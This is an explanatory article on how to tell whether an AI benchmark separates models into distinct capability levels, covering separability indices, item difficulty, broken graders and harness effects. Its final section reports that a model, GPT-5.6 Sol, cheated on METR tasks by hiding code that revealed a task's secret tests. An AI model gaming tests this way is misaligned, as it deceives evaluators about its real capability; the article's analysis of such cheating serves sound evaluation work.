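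The discrimination score combines the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the scores with the share of model pairs whose gap exceeds 2% of the range between the best and worst models. Zhu and colleagues describe this threshold as a filter for noise, but it shrinks as the models get closer together, whereas noise doesn't. HumanEval gets the maximum share of 1.0, from only four models. Given the published spread, 2% of the range is less than 0.4 points there, and one of HumanEval's 164 problems is worth 0.6. A lead of one problem is therefore enough to exceed the threshold, although with single, paired runs, two mid-scoring models must differ by roughly 8 points for the gap to be significant. Zhu and colleagues varied the threshold between 0.5% and 5% of the range and found that the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, so the ranking doesn't depend on their exact choice. But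 any percentage of the range would have the same flaw.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) has the best evidence that an index predicts something useful. It studies how developers choose training data for a large model. A developer can train a small model on each of two datasets and compare the small models on a benchmark, but this saves money only if large models trained on the same datasets would rank in the same order.

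Their index divides a benchmark's signal by its noise:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few checkpoints / their mean

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Scores go up and down between checkpoints even near the end of training. Heineman and colleagues found that measuring this variation can substitute for measuring the variation between complete training runs, and it takes less compute.

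They tested the index on models trained with 25 different datasets, using small models of 60 to 750 million parameters to predict the order of models with about a billion parameters. The share of pairs that the small models put in the right order is the benchmark's *decision accuracy*. The ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy across benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise alone correlated well with it. The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios formed a test with a higher ratio than all of MMLU, and switching to them raised decision accuracy by 2.6%.

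This is good evidence for using the ratio to choose benchmarks during development, but not for using it to count levels. Heineman and colleagues say they want scores that are widely and evenly distributed, but their formula doesn't measure evenness. The models in the middle affect the signal only through the mean, so the signal is the same whether they are spread evenly between the best and worst scores or split equally between the two extremes. The noise term leaves out item-sampling noise, and it requires training checkpoints, which an evaluator who buys access to a commercial model can't get.

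### Separability

"Separability" more often means the share of all model pairs that a benchmark resolves. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this measure with Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to 500 demanding user requests. The paper counted a pair as separated if the two models' 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. For 20 leading models of early 2024, Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87.4% of the 190 pairs, while MT-Bench, an older test with 160 prompts, separated 22.6%.

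Unlike the spread indices, this one depends on the number of items. *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a benchmark of questions about tables, used the same rule and got values from 38% to just over 71% on individual datasets, and 79% with all of them combined.

Park and Kim (2026), in *PRISM-VLM*, replaced the overlap rule with a better test, a paired bootstrap of 2,000 resamples for each pair of models. Their benchmark compares 42 small or cheap models that interpret images. Each of its 6,238 items tests a model in seven ways, for example by asking it to count objects or by pressing it to abandon a correct answer, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the seven averages. The benchmark separated 97.0% of the 861 pairs, compared with between 44% and 80% for the 15 older benchmarks that supplied its items.

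Some of that advantage comes from having more items. When Park and Kim reduced their benchmark to the size of each of five older ones, it still separated 81% to 88% of pairs, compared with 44% to 75% for the older benchmarks. This comparison isn't quite equal, because each item in PRISM-VLM produces up to seven scores, rather than one as in the older benchmarks. Park and Kim claim only statistical separation, and say they haven't shown that the scores predict how well models perform in use.

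A high separability figure is meaningful only if the reader knows how separability was defined. The figures from Arena-Hard-Auto and PRISM-VLM aren't directly comparable, because the overlap rule is much stricter than a paired test. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024) uses another definition. It splits a benchmark's data in half, finds the pairs of models that both halves rank the same way, and reports how often the full data give the same order. Two of its three ranking methods scored 100% on every benchmark, but that score doesn't show how many levels a benchmark resolves.

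### Two panels that mislead the indices

Two hypothetical panels show how far these indices can be from the number of levels. In each panel, the models take a benchmark of 100 right/wrong items, and their errors are independent.

In the first panel, five models score 10% and five score 90%. The benchmark shows two levels, since every model in the upper group beats every model in the lower one and no other pair differs. In the second panel, one model scores 25%, eighteen score 50% and one scores 75%. This benchmark shows three levels, since each 25-point gap is 3.8 standard errors. That is significant even after a Bonferroni correction for 190 pairs.

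| | Five at 10%, five at 90% | One at 25%, eighteen at 50%, one at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Levels (longest chain) | 2 | 3 |
| Separation index G | 13.3 | 1.25 |
| Strata H | 18 | 2 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.40 | 0.025 |
| Discriminability score | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Health Index, 10th to 90th percentile | 0.80 | 0 |
| Health Index, share of pairs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Signal (range / mean) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
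| Separability | 55.6% | 19.5% |

Every index in the table is higher for the two-level panel than for the three-level panel. The two-level result is rated good on the discriminability score, and the three-level result is rated minimal. The Health Index behaves similarly. Its published component scores imply that its discrimination score is about 0.87 times the percentile distance plus 0.45 times the share of pairs, minus 0.01. The two-level panel would then score about 0.94, higher than any of Zhu and colleagues' ten example benchmarks.

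The strata formula gives 18 levels for ten models. It treats the standard deviation of 40 points as that of a bell curve running from −30% to 130% (50 ± 80), and counts how many levels would fit in that range. A rough version of Wright's stepping method gives only about a dozen levels for a 100-item benchmark on the real scale from 0% to 100%, and the models occupy two of them.

The benchmark has only limited success on the second panel, even though it separates three levels. It can't help anyone choose among the eighteen models in the middle, which make up 153 of the 190 pairs. The low separability reflects this, but the number of levels doesn't. Separability and the longest chain therefore measure different things, and an evaluator has good reason to report both.

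### When separability guarantees three levels

A high enough separability does prove that a benchmark shows three levels. The proof uses Mantel's theorem, a result from 1907 about networks. Suppose a panel has K models and no three of them are all resolved from each other. The theorem limits how many resolved pairs there can be:

1. Pick the model that belongs to the most resolved pairs, and let d be the number of models it is resolved from.
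2. No two of those d models can be resolved from each other, because they would form a resolved trio with the first model.
3. Every resolved pair must therefore include at least one of the other K − d models. Each of these belongs to at most d resolved pairs, so the total is at most d(K − d).
4. This product is largest when d is half of K, so the total is at most K²/4.

A panel has K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and dividing the limit by that number turns it into a share:

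K²/4 ÷ K(K − 1)/2 = K / (2(K − 1))

If separability is above this value, at least three models are all resolved from one another. These three can also be ranked by score, because a paired test always favours the model with the higher score.

| Models | Pairs | Limit | Resolved pairs that guarantee three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 60.0% | 10 |
| 10 | 45 | 55.6% | 26 |
| 14 | 91 | 53.8% | 50 |
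| 20 | 190 | 52.6% | 101 |
| 42 | 861 | 51.2% | 442 |

The panel with five models at 10% and five at 90% has 25 resolved pairs out of 45, which is exactly the limit of 55.6%. It has only two levels, so a lower limit would not work for ten models. Any additional resolved pair would have to be inside one of the two groups, which would create a third level.

A benchmark below the limit may still show three levels, as the panel with eighteen models in the middle does at 19.5%. In real data, Yang and Wang's harder problems produce their chain of three with a corrected separability of only 28.6%. MT-Bench's 22.6% therefore doesn't show that it fails the three-level check.

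Turán's theorem extends the result to longer chains. If separability is above (1 − 1/r) × K/(K − 1), the benchmark shows at least r + 1 levels. Arena-Hard-Auto's separability of 87.4% would imply at least six levels among its 20 models.

The theorem assumes the resolved pairs really differ, so its conclusion has 95% confidence only if the tests used to resolve them correct for the number of pairs. Without a correction, about 43 of 861 pairs of equally able models would look different by chance. The overlap rule makes fewer errors, but if the scores are independent and equally precise, it would still falsely separate about one of 190 pairs of equally able models.

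Park and Kim report that a Bonferroni correction lowers PRISM-VLM's separability only from 97.0% to 94.5%. This is far above 51.2%, the limit beyond which a benchmark must have at least three levels, and by Turán's theorem it implies at least 13. The 94.5% figure may be imprecise, because the correction requires p-values below 0.00006, which are too small to measure by counting over 2,000 resamples. But the benchmark could lose more than 300 of its resolved pairs and still be above the limit.

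### Screening and certifying

An evaluator who has the results for every item can find the longest chain directly, without Mantel's theorem. The theorem is more useful for reading other people's papers, which may report separability but not the results for each pair. If the reported separability comes from corrected tests and exceeds the theorem's limit, it is enough to establish three levels. No value of the other indices is enough, because the two-cluster panel would pass almost any threshold on them.

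These indices can still help an evaluator screen a draft benchmark. The mean absolute deviation is useful when compared with the value expected from chance alone, which is about 0.8 times the standard error of a single score if the models' errors are independent. On 100 items with scores near 50%, that value is 0.04. If the draft's deviation is no higher, the draft probably needs work before the evaluator runs more models, although a few outlying models could still form a chain.

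G is better suited to planning the length of a benchmark. The Winsteps manual gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how reliability changes as a test gets longer. Written in terms of G, it becomes:

items needed = current items × (target G / current G)²

If a pilot with 25 items has a reliability of 0.5, its G is 1. Reaching G = 2 would take 100 similar items in total, and reaching G = 3 would take 225. The evaluator should look at a plot of the scores before relying on this calculation. If the models form two distant groups, G will already be high, and adding items will raise it further without necessarily producing a third level.

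## Why do models bunch together, and what can be changed?

A benchmark that shows only one or two levels may need harder items, easier items, a better grader or simply more items. Each remedy costs money, and most help with only one or two causes of bunching. The evaluator can usually narrow down the cause by counting how many models in the panel solved each item, which requires item-by-item results as well as total scores.

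### Item difficulty and information

In psychometrics, the *Rasch model* gives the chance that someone of ability θ solves an item of difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

An AI model's chance of answering an item correctly follows a logistic curve, the same S-shape that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses for whole benchmarks. The chance is 50% when the item's difficulty equals the model's ability, 88% when the item is two units easier, and 98% when it is four units easier.

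Suppose three models with abilities of −2, 0 and 2 take two benchmarks:

| Item difficulties | Ability −2 | Ability 0 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Half at −4, half at +4 | 44% | 50% | 56% |

The three scores average 50% on both benchmarks, so a benchmark can have an average near 50% and still separate the models poorly. On the second benchmark, half the items are too easy for all three models and the other half are too hard. The strongest model solves nearly all the easy items and 12% of the hard ones, while the weakest solves 88% of the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones. If the evaluator named the three models in advance and wanted 90% power to detect each gap, the first benchmark would need about 26 items and the second about 226.

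The slope of the curve measures how much information an item gives about a model at a given ability. In the Rasch model this slope is p(1 − p), where p is the tested model's chance of solving the item, and psychometricians call it the item's *information*. It is 0.25 when p is 50%, about 0.10 at 88% and about 0.02 at 98%. Information adds up across items, so one item at a model's ability gives as much information as about 14 items that are four units too easy or too hard. Real items vary in slope, and models can guess the answers to some of them, so the curve is more useful for planning a benchmark than for describing one exactly.

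### Ceiling

When a benchmark has a ceiling, the strongest models get close to full marks and every model solves most of the items. The Indian financial regulation benchmark in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* partly has this problem. Of its 406 items, 148 are *zero-information items*, which don't separate any pair of the twelve models. All twelve solved 143 of these, and none solved the other five. Another 72 items separate only one model from the other eleven.

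The remaining items probably aren't enough to show three levels. A typical pair of models disagrees on 22.9% of the items, which gives the gap between their scores a standard error of about 2.4 points. After a Bonferroni correction for 66 pairs, a gap must be about 8 points to be significant. Three levels require two such gaps, or about 16 points, but the scores span only 14.5 points, from 75.1% to 89.7%. Three models chosen in advance could still show three levels, because each gap would then need to be only about 4.7 points. Both thresholds are somewhat too low, because the items come from just 34 documents.

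Deleting the zero-information items wouldn't help separate the models. The best model solved 59 more items than the worst, and deletion would raise that gap from 14.5% of 406 items to 22.9% of the remaining 258. But the p-value would stay the same, because McNemar's test uses only the items on which two models disagree. The benchmark needs harder items in place of the zero-information ones. Yang and Wang added harder items when most of their panel solved the standard mechanics problems.

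If two models both score near the maximum on a benchmark, their similar scores are weak evidence that they are equally good. In *FrontierMat*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 330 problems about the results of materials research. The official version scored 36.7%, and a version they had trained further on materials science scored 55.4%. On MaScQA, a set of 650 questions from a graduate entrance exam, the same two models scored 94.8% and 94.9%.

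Some of the 18.7-point gap may reflect test technique, because the extra training included practice questions in similar formats. But the further-trained version also gained 8.6 and 14.0 points on two other materials benchmarks, so the models do seem to differ, and MaScQA seems too easy to show the difference.

Difficulty labels don't reliably show whether an item is hard enough, and a small pilot is a better guide. Items in the financial benchmark are labelled easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps they require, but accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the twelve models.

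Hard items can also be expensive to write. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that the cost rises faster and faster as models improve, because fewer experts can write suitable problems. Its formal model assumes this, and its evidence on experts' pay comes from micro1, a company with a commercial interest in such work.

Evaluators can sometimes make an existing item harder by raising the standard for success. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined benchmarks that ask AI systems to make software run faster and compare the result with a reference solution. On 384 of 450 tasks, at least one of ten public submissions matched or beat the reference. They suggest that future benchmarks may need stronger references, which would make it easier to distinguish better models.

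### Floor

At a floor, all models fail almost every item. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) consists of small games without instructions, so a model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. At its launch in March 2026, four leading models scored 0.50%, 0.40%, 0.20% and 0.10% on a set of 55 games.

These differences reflect very little success in the games. Later levels of each game count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the marks and the last is worth 5/15. A score of 0.50% across 55 games equals 27.5% of the marks for one game, about what a model would get for completing the first level of four such games as efficiently as a person. A score of 0.10% is less than the marks for one of those levels. The first levels are tutorials, and the designers accept that random play will sometimes solve them.

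The order of models that score near zero is unreliable. According to the blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, both below the older Opus 4.6.

A floor can disappear within months. The Decoder reported that summer that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official harness, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across six reasoning-effort settings, so items that had barely separated models in March now produced large differences. An evaluator who finds a floor should add easier items but keep the hard ones for later models.

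Before writing any items, the evaluator should check the harness. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two settings (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The evaluator also needs evidence that the items can be solved. ARC Prize gave each ARC-AGI-3 game to ten people and kept it only if at least two completed every level the first time they played it.

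### A gap in item difficulty

A benchmark can have plenty of easy items and plenty of hard ones but few in between, like the one with items at −4 and +4. Of FrontierMat's 330 problems, 105 were solved by all five general-purpose models and 129 (39%) by none. Only the other 96 (29%) separate any of the five models by whether they gave the exact answer, even though the models' average score of 49% looks ideal.

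The five models scored between 45.0% and 53.7%. Chen, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better than DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. They found no significant difference between GPT-6 Sol and either Astra or DeepSeek, or between Claude Opus 5.5 and either DeepSeek or GLM. Three levels would require a significant difference between DeepSeek and GLM, which are only 2.6 points apart, so the benchmark probably separates only two levels among these five models.

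Similar models can also produce this pattern. If five models have nearly the same abilities, they will tend to solve and fail the same items, even if the difficulties are evenly spread. Running a much weaker model helps distinguish this cause from a true gap in difficulty, which would leave the weaker model's score almost as high as the others'. The official Qwen model scored 8.3 points below the lowest of the five, so similarity between the leading models probably explains part of the bunching on FrontierMat.

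Writing items at the missing difficulty fixes a true gap. An item separates two models best when its difficulty is midway between their abilities. For models with abilities 0 and 2, an item at difficulty 1 gives chances of a correct answer of 27% and 73%, a difference of 46 points, while an item at difficulty 4 gives 2% and 12%. The evaluator can often make such items by combining two easy ones or by simplifying hard ones, for example by supplying an intermediate result.

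### Partial credit

Partial credit can also fill a gap. A task that every model fails can still separate them if some get further than others. This works only if the models reach some of the milestones. *ARC-AGI-3* gives credit for each level completed, but it still had a floor effect at launch because the models completed so few levels.

The formula for partial credit also affects which models a benchmark can separate. In *ARC-AGI-3*, a model's score for a completed level is the square of its efficiency relative to the human baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes four times as many gets about 6%. Without squaring, they would get 50% and 25%. ARC Prize chose the square to separate near-human play from clearly worse play, but squaring also pushes weak models' scores closer together.

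On FrontierMat, the rule for partial credit may determine which model comes first. Most of its problems have several correct options. A model gets half marks if it selects some of the correct options and no wrong ones, but nothing if it selects even one wrong option. GPT-6 Astra got half marks on 30% of the 232 multi-answer problems, which gave it about 10 of its 53.7 points. The other four general-purpose models selected all the correct options plus at least one wrong one on 35% to 49% of these problems, compared with 19% for Astra.

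If those answers also earned half marks, Astra would gain about 7 points and GPT-6 Sol at least 12, which would put Sol ahead. Astra's lead therefore partly reflects its caution under the current rule. But the alternative rule would let a model get at least half marks on every multi-answer problem by selecting every option. Marks for milestones that require real progress, such as a correct intermediate result, are less open to this problem than marks for partly correct guesses.

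Milestones within a task also aren't independent items. If 100 tasks have four milestones each and the differences between two models have an intraclass correlation of 0.5 within tasks, the 400 marks give about as much information as 160 independent marks.

### Broken items and graders

An item is broken if a correct answer can fail or an incorrect one can pass. One sign is that weak models solve it and strong ones don't. Another is that strong models agree on an answer that the grader rejects. On 81 of FrontierMat's 129 unsolved problems, at least three of the five models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. The models may share a misconception, or the answer key may be wrong, so these problems are worth a second review.

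Even carefully written benchmarks can have many broken items. Experts wrote and checked FrontierMath's problems, but in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar.

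SWE-bench Pro tests whether models can make changes to real software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it as a replacement for the older SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

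The audit began with an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the total. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and marked 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the total. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

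OpenAI found four main faults:

- Some tests demanded details that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions failed.
- Some instructions left out requirements that a model couldn't reasonably infer.
- Some tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions passed.
- Some instructions pointed towards the wrong behaviour.

The top score on the public SWE-bench Pro tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the broken tasks, about 30% of the total, were impossible to pass, no model could have exceeded about 70%, so the best models must be passing some of them. Some of these passes may come from weak tests, and others from luck or memory of the original code.

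A task that models sometimes pass for irrelevant reasons makes capability levels harder to separate than an impossible task does. If 30% of tasks are impossible, the benchmark is about as precise as one with 30% fewer tasks. If passing those tasks is instead a coin toss, the gap between two models' scores still shrinks by 30% but the noise hardly falls, so the benchmark is about as precise as one with half as many tasks.

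Repairing a grader can also reduce the number of levels a benchmark separates. On the financial benchmark, string matching rejected 99 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill's answers outside the yes/no questions, and an AI judge accepted 93 of them. When either the string match or the judge could mark an answer correct, the spread of scores across the twelve models fell from 14.5 points to 3.9. This rule can only raise scores, so it moves every model towards the maximum score. When the judge could also reject answers that string matching had accepted, the spread was 7.6 points.

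Formatting probably caused some of the original spread, and losing that part is an improvement. But the judge was a small model, and it agreed with a second AI judge on only 79.9% of the answers both marked. A repaired grader therefore needs checking against human decisions, on both the answers it accepts and those it rejects.

### Too few items and noisy runs

If the items have a good range of difficulty and the models' scores are spread out but few pairs of models are resolved, the benchmark may be too small. The hardest tier of FrontierMath has 43 problems after corrections, and scores normally use only the 41 that aren't public. With 41 problems, the smallest detectable gap between two mid-scoring models is about 22 points by Wang's rule of thumb.

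Uneven weights can make a large benchmark as imprecise as a small one. SWE-fficiency, one of the benchmarks in the study of software speed, has 498 tasks. Chen, Sun and colleagues found that its scoring rule gave a submission's ten worst tasks between 58.5% and 82.8% of the total weight. Even if those ten shared their weight equally, the score would be about as precise as an average over 15 to 29 equally weighted tasks. An evaluator may be able to fix this by changing the scoring rule, without writing new tasks. When Chen, Sun and colleagues limited the penalty for bad results, six of eight submissions changed rank.

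Rerun noise is the likely cause if one model's scores vary between runs by about as much as different models' scores vary from one another. Whether to add runs or items depends on their cost. Under the earlier variance formula, a fixed budget gives the most precision when the number of runs is about

R = √( (V_reruns / V_items) × (cost of writing an item / cost of one attempt by the whole panel) )

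Suppose V_reruns is three times V_items, an item costs $120 to write and check, and one attempt at it by the whole panel costs $10. The best number of runs per item is √(3 × 12), or six. If a program can generate items for $3 each, one run per item is enough, and the rest of the money is better spent on new items.

Sometimes the noise is normal but the effect each item measures is too small. Chen, Sun and colleagues ran the reference solutions of three benchmarks on four types of machine, three times on each. On SWE-Perf, the typical reference solution changed running time by only 0.03%, while repeated measurements varied by 1.41 percentage points. Only 11 of its 140 reference solutions passed the benchmark's own validity rule every time. The other two benchmarks had more variable measurements, but their typical reference solution cut running time by more than half.

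Averaging over reruns is impractical on SWE-Perf, because reducing the noise to half the size of the typical effect would take more than 7,000 runs per task. Workloads that put more strain on the slow part of the program would work better, because they would make the effect larger.

### Models that really are alike

Models may also bunch together because they have similar ability. On the financial benchmark, GPT-OSS 120B solved 313 items and GPT-OSS 20B solved 312, and their scores were identical on three of the four types of question. Scores differed much more between other models, so a general failure of the benchmark probably doesn't explain this near-tie.

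If the two models disagree on as many items as a typical pair, though, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −4 to 5 points. An evaluator who only cares about gaps of at least 5 points could reasonably treat the models as equally able, but one who cares about 2-point gaps would need more items. If the interval shrinks around zero as items are added, the evaluator should add a different model to the panel or report the tie.

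### Range against precision

With a fixed number of items, an evaluator has to choose between measuring a narrow range of ability precisely and measuring a wide range less precisely. The table shows the standard error of a model's estimated ability for three arrangements of 120 items, calculated with the Rasch model. Lower numbers mean more precise estimates.

| Item difficulties | Ability 0 | Ability −2 or 2 | Ability −4 or 4 |
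|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 at 0 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| 24 each at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 60 at −4 and 60 at 4 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

For three models with abilities of −2, 0 and 2, setting every item's difficulty to 0 works best. These items can distinguish two models near 0 if they are about 0.5 units apart, compared with 0.8 for evenly spread items. But at an ability of 4, they can distinguish only models about 1.9 units apart, compared with 0.9 for the spread items. A benchmark for choosing among current leading models should therefore concentrate its item difficulties near those models' abilities. If it also has to measure next year's models, it needs a wider spread and more items in total.

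### Revising without tuning to the panel

An evaluator who keeps changing a benchmark until it separates the panel can create levels that don't exist. Suppose two equally able models each solve half of 400 items, with independent errors. About 100 items will favour model A and about 100 will favour model B. An evaluator who believes A is stronger may think the items that favour B are broken and delete half of them. That leaves a split of 100 to 50, which would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries, but A's lead would disappear on new items.

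Freezing all the items before running any model prevents this, and Chen, Huang and colleagues did so for FrontierMat. The drawback is that nobody could correct its gap in difficulty before the test. A compromise is to develop the benchmark on one set of items and models and test it on another:

1. The evaluator runs development models on development items, looks for the causes of bunching and revises the benchmark freely.
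2. The evaluator turns the revisions into written rules, such as "every problem needs at least three dependent steps", and freezes the rules, grader, harness, scoring formula and smallest meaningful gap.
3. Writers produce fresh items under these rules, and reviewers check them without seeing any model's results.
4. The evaluator runs models that played no part in development on the fresh items and counts the levels.

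The fresh set has to be large enough to pass the check by itself, since the development results don't count. If it fails and the evaluator uses its results to make further changes, it becomes development data and the next test needs another fresh set.

Reviewers may still find broken items after the final run. To avoid favouring the expected order of the models, they should judge each item before learning which models passed it. The engineers in OpenAI's audit similarly formed a view from the instructions, tests and reference solution before they looked at the automated analysis or the model's attempt. Reviewers should also check items that the models passed, because an audit of only the strongest model's failures will mostly find errors whose correction raises that model's score.

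### Causes, signs and remedies

Several causes can occur together, so the evaluator should check the harness and grader before paying for new items.

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Every model solves most items, and the best are near full marks | Harder items, or a higher standard for success on existing ones |
| Floor | Almost every item defeats every model, although people can solve them | Check the harness, then add easier items or reachable milestones |
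| Gap in item difficulty | All models solve one group of items and fail the rest, and even a much weaker model scores almost as well | Items of intermediate difficulty, or partial credit |
| Broken items or grader | Weak models pass items that strong ones fail, or strong models agree on a rejected answer | Review without seeing model results, then repair or remove |
| Too few items | Scores are spread out, but tests resolve few pairs | More items, or more even weights |
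| Rerun noise | One model's scores vary between runs about as much as scores vary between models | More runs if items are expensive, more items if they are cheap, or tasks with larger effects |
| Similar models | The benchmark separates other pairs, and the interval for this gap shrinks around zero as items are added | A different panel, or a reported tie |

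## If three levels appear, are they levels of capability?

A chain of three resolved models shows that their scores differ by more than noise, but not why. The models may differ in the ability the evaluator wants to measure. They may also differ in how well they suit the harness, how often they cheat, how they fill in an answer form, or whether they saw the questions in training. Adding items doesn't reveal which of these explains the gap, because a larger benchmark only measures the same gap more precisely.

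### The harness

ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model and the games were the same, but the harness was different. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and it uses *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. ARC Prize ran both at six reasoning-effort settings:

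| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the low, medium and max settings score more than 20 points apart, so one model could appear to be at three capability levels. In the Provider Adapter harness, all six settings score near the ceiling, and the same games probably wouldn't separate any of them.

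Readers can also create a false gap by comparing scores from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only the second score came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far ahead.

OpenAI attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its explanation is plausible because it trains its models to work with retained reasoning,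 and ARC Prize's results for Astra also support it.

A harness can change the levels if it helps some models more than others, but not if it lowers every model's score by the same number of points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that adding a single search assistant to the harness reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), changing the harness also reversed the order of models within a benchmark.

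Some apparent harness effects may be rerun noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by one of 15 customer service tasks (0.067) with one harness and by three with another. Rerunning a single model could move its score by two tasks, which is as much as the lead changed. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares changing the harness with rerunning the same one, and finds that the harness makes a real difference for some models. For instance, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher over two runs with one harness than with another. But a harness that helps one model can hurt another.

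### More tasks don't fix a harness problem

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimate how far each source of variation affects a ranking. Their formula extends the reliability formula used for the separation index. For a benchmark with n tasks that the evaluator runs in h harnesses, the reliability of a ranking of models is:

reliability = V_model / ( V_model + V_task/n + V_harness/h + V_rest/(n × h) )

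V_model is the variance in the models' average ability across tasks and harnesses. V_task measures how much the models' relative positions change from task to task, and V_harness how much they change from harness to harness. V_rest covers everything else. As n grows, the terms that contain n shrink to zero, leaving a limit that no number of tasks can exceed:

V_model / ( V_model + V_harness/h )

Suppose V_harness is half of V_model. With one harness, reliability can't exceed 1/1.5, or 0.67, however many tasks the benchmark has. Under the strata formula, three levels need a reliability of 0.8, which two harnesses would reach only with an unlimited number of tasks. With three harnesses, the limit is 0.86.

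Hardy and colleagues applied the method to 22 benchmarks of AI agents. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and harness had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the models themselves had reliabilities between 0.15 and 0.84, and adding any number of tasks would have raised these by at most about 0.10. The figures for individual benchmarks are rough, since nine had only two or three harnesses each, but the difference is large enough to matter for counting levels. Three levels found with one harness can be weak evidence that the models themselves differ, even when they are strong evidence that the three combinations do.

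### Matching the harness to the claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends a different setup for each kind of claim:

- To show that a system has a capability, the evaluator should use the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have.
- To compare systems, the evaluator should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one shared harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance.
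- To test safeguards, the evaluator should use a setup that produces the strongest attack a realistic adversary could make.

If each system runs in a harness optimised for it, OpenAI recommends labelling the result as a comparison of systems or of performance under strong elicitation.

The three-level check compares models, so it needs a fixed setup. But a shared harness may still favour some models. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness was the same for every model, but it discarded reasoning that OpenAI's models rely on. OpenAI suggests its own Codex CLI as a possible shared harness for coding, which could favour OpenAI's models. Using several harnesses from different developers would be safer than using one.

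The token budget also has to be large enough. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest budget. If the evaluator stops every model early, the benchmark may separate fast models from slower ones that would have matched them with more tokens.

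To check for a harness effect, the evaluator chooses a second harness before seeing any results and runs the chain in it. If both gaps are significant in both harnesses, the levels are unlikely to come from one setup. If the order changes, the evaluator can report levels only for those combinations of model and harness.

### Cheating and refusals

A model can pass a task without doing it. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about a task's secret tests.

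METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it found that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended mainly on how it counted the cheating:

| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
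| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

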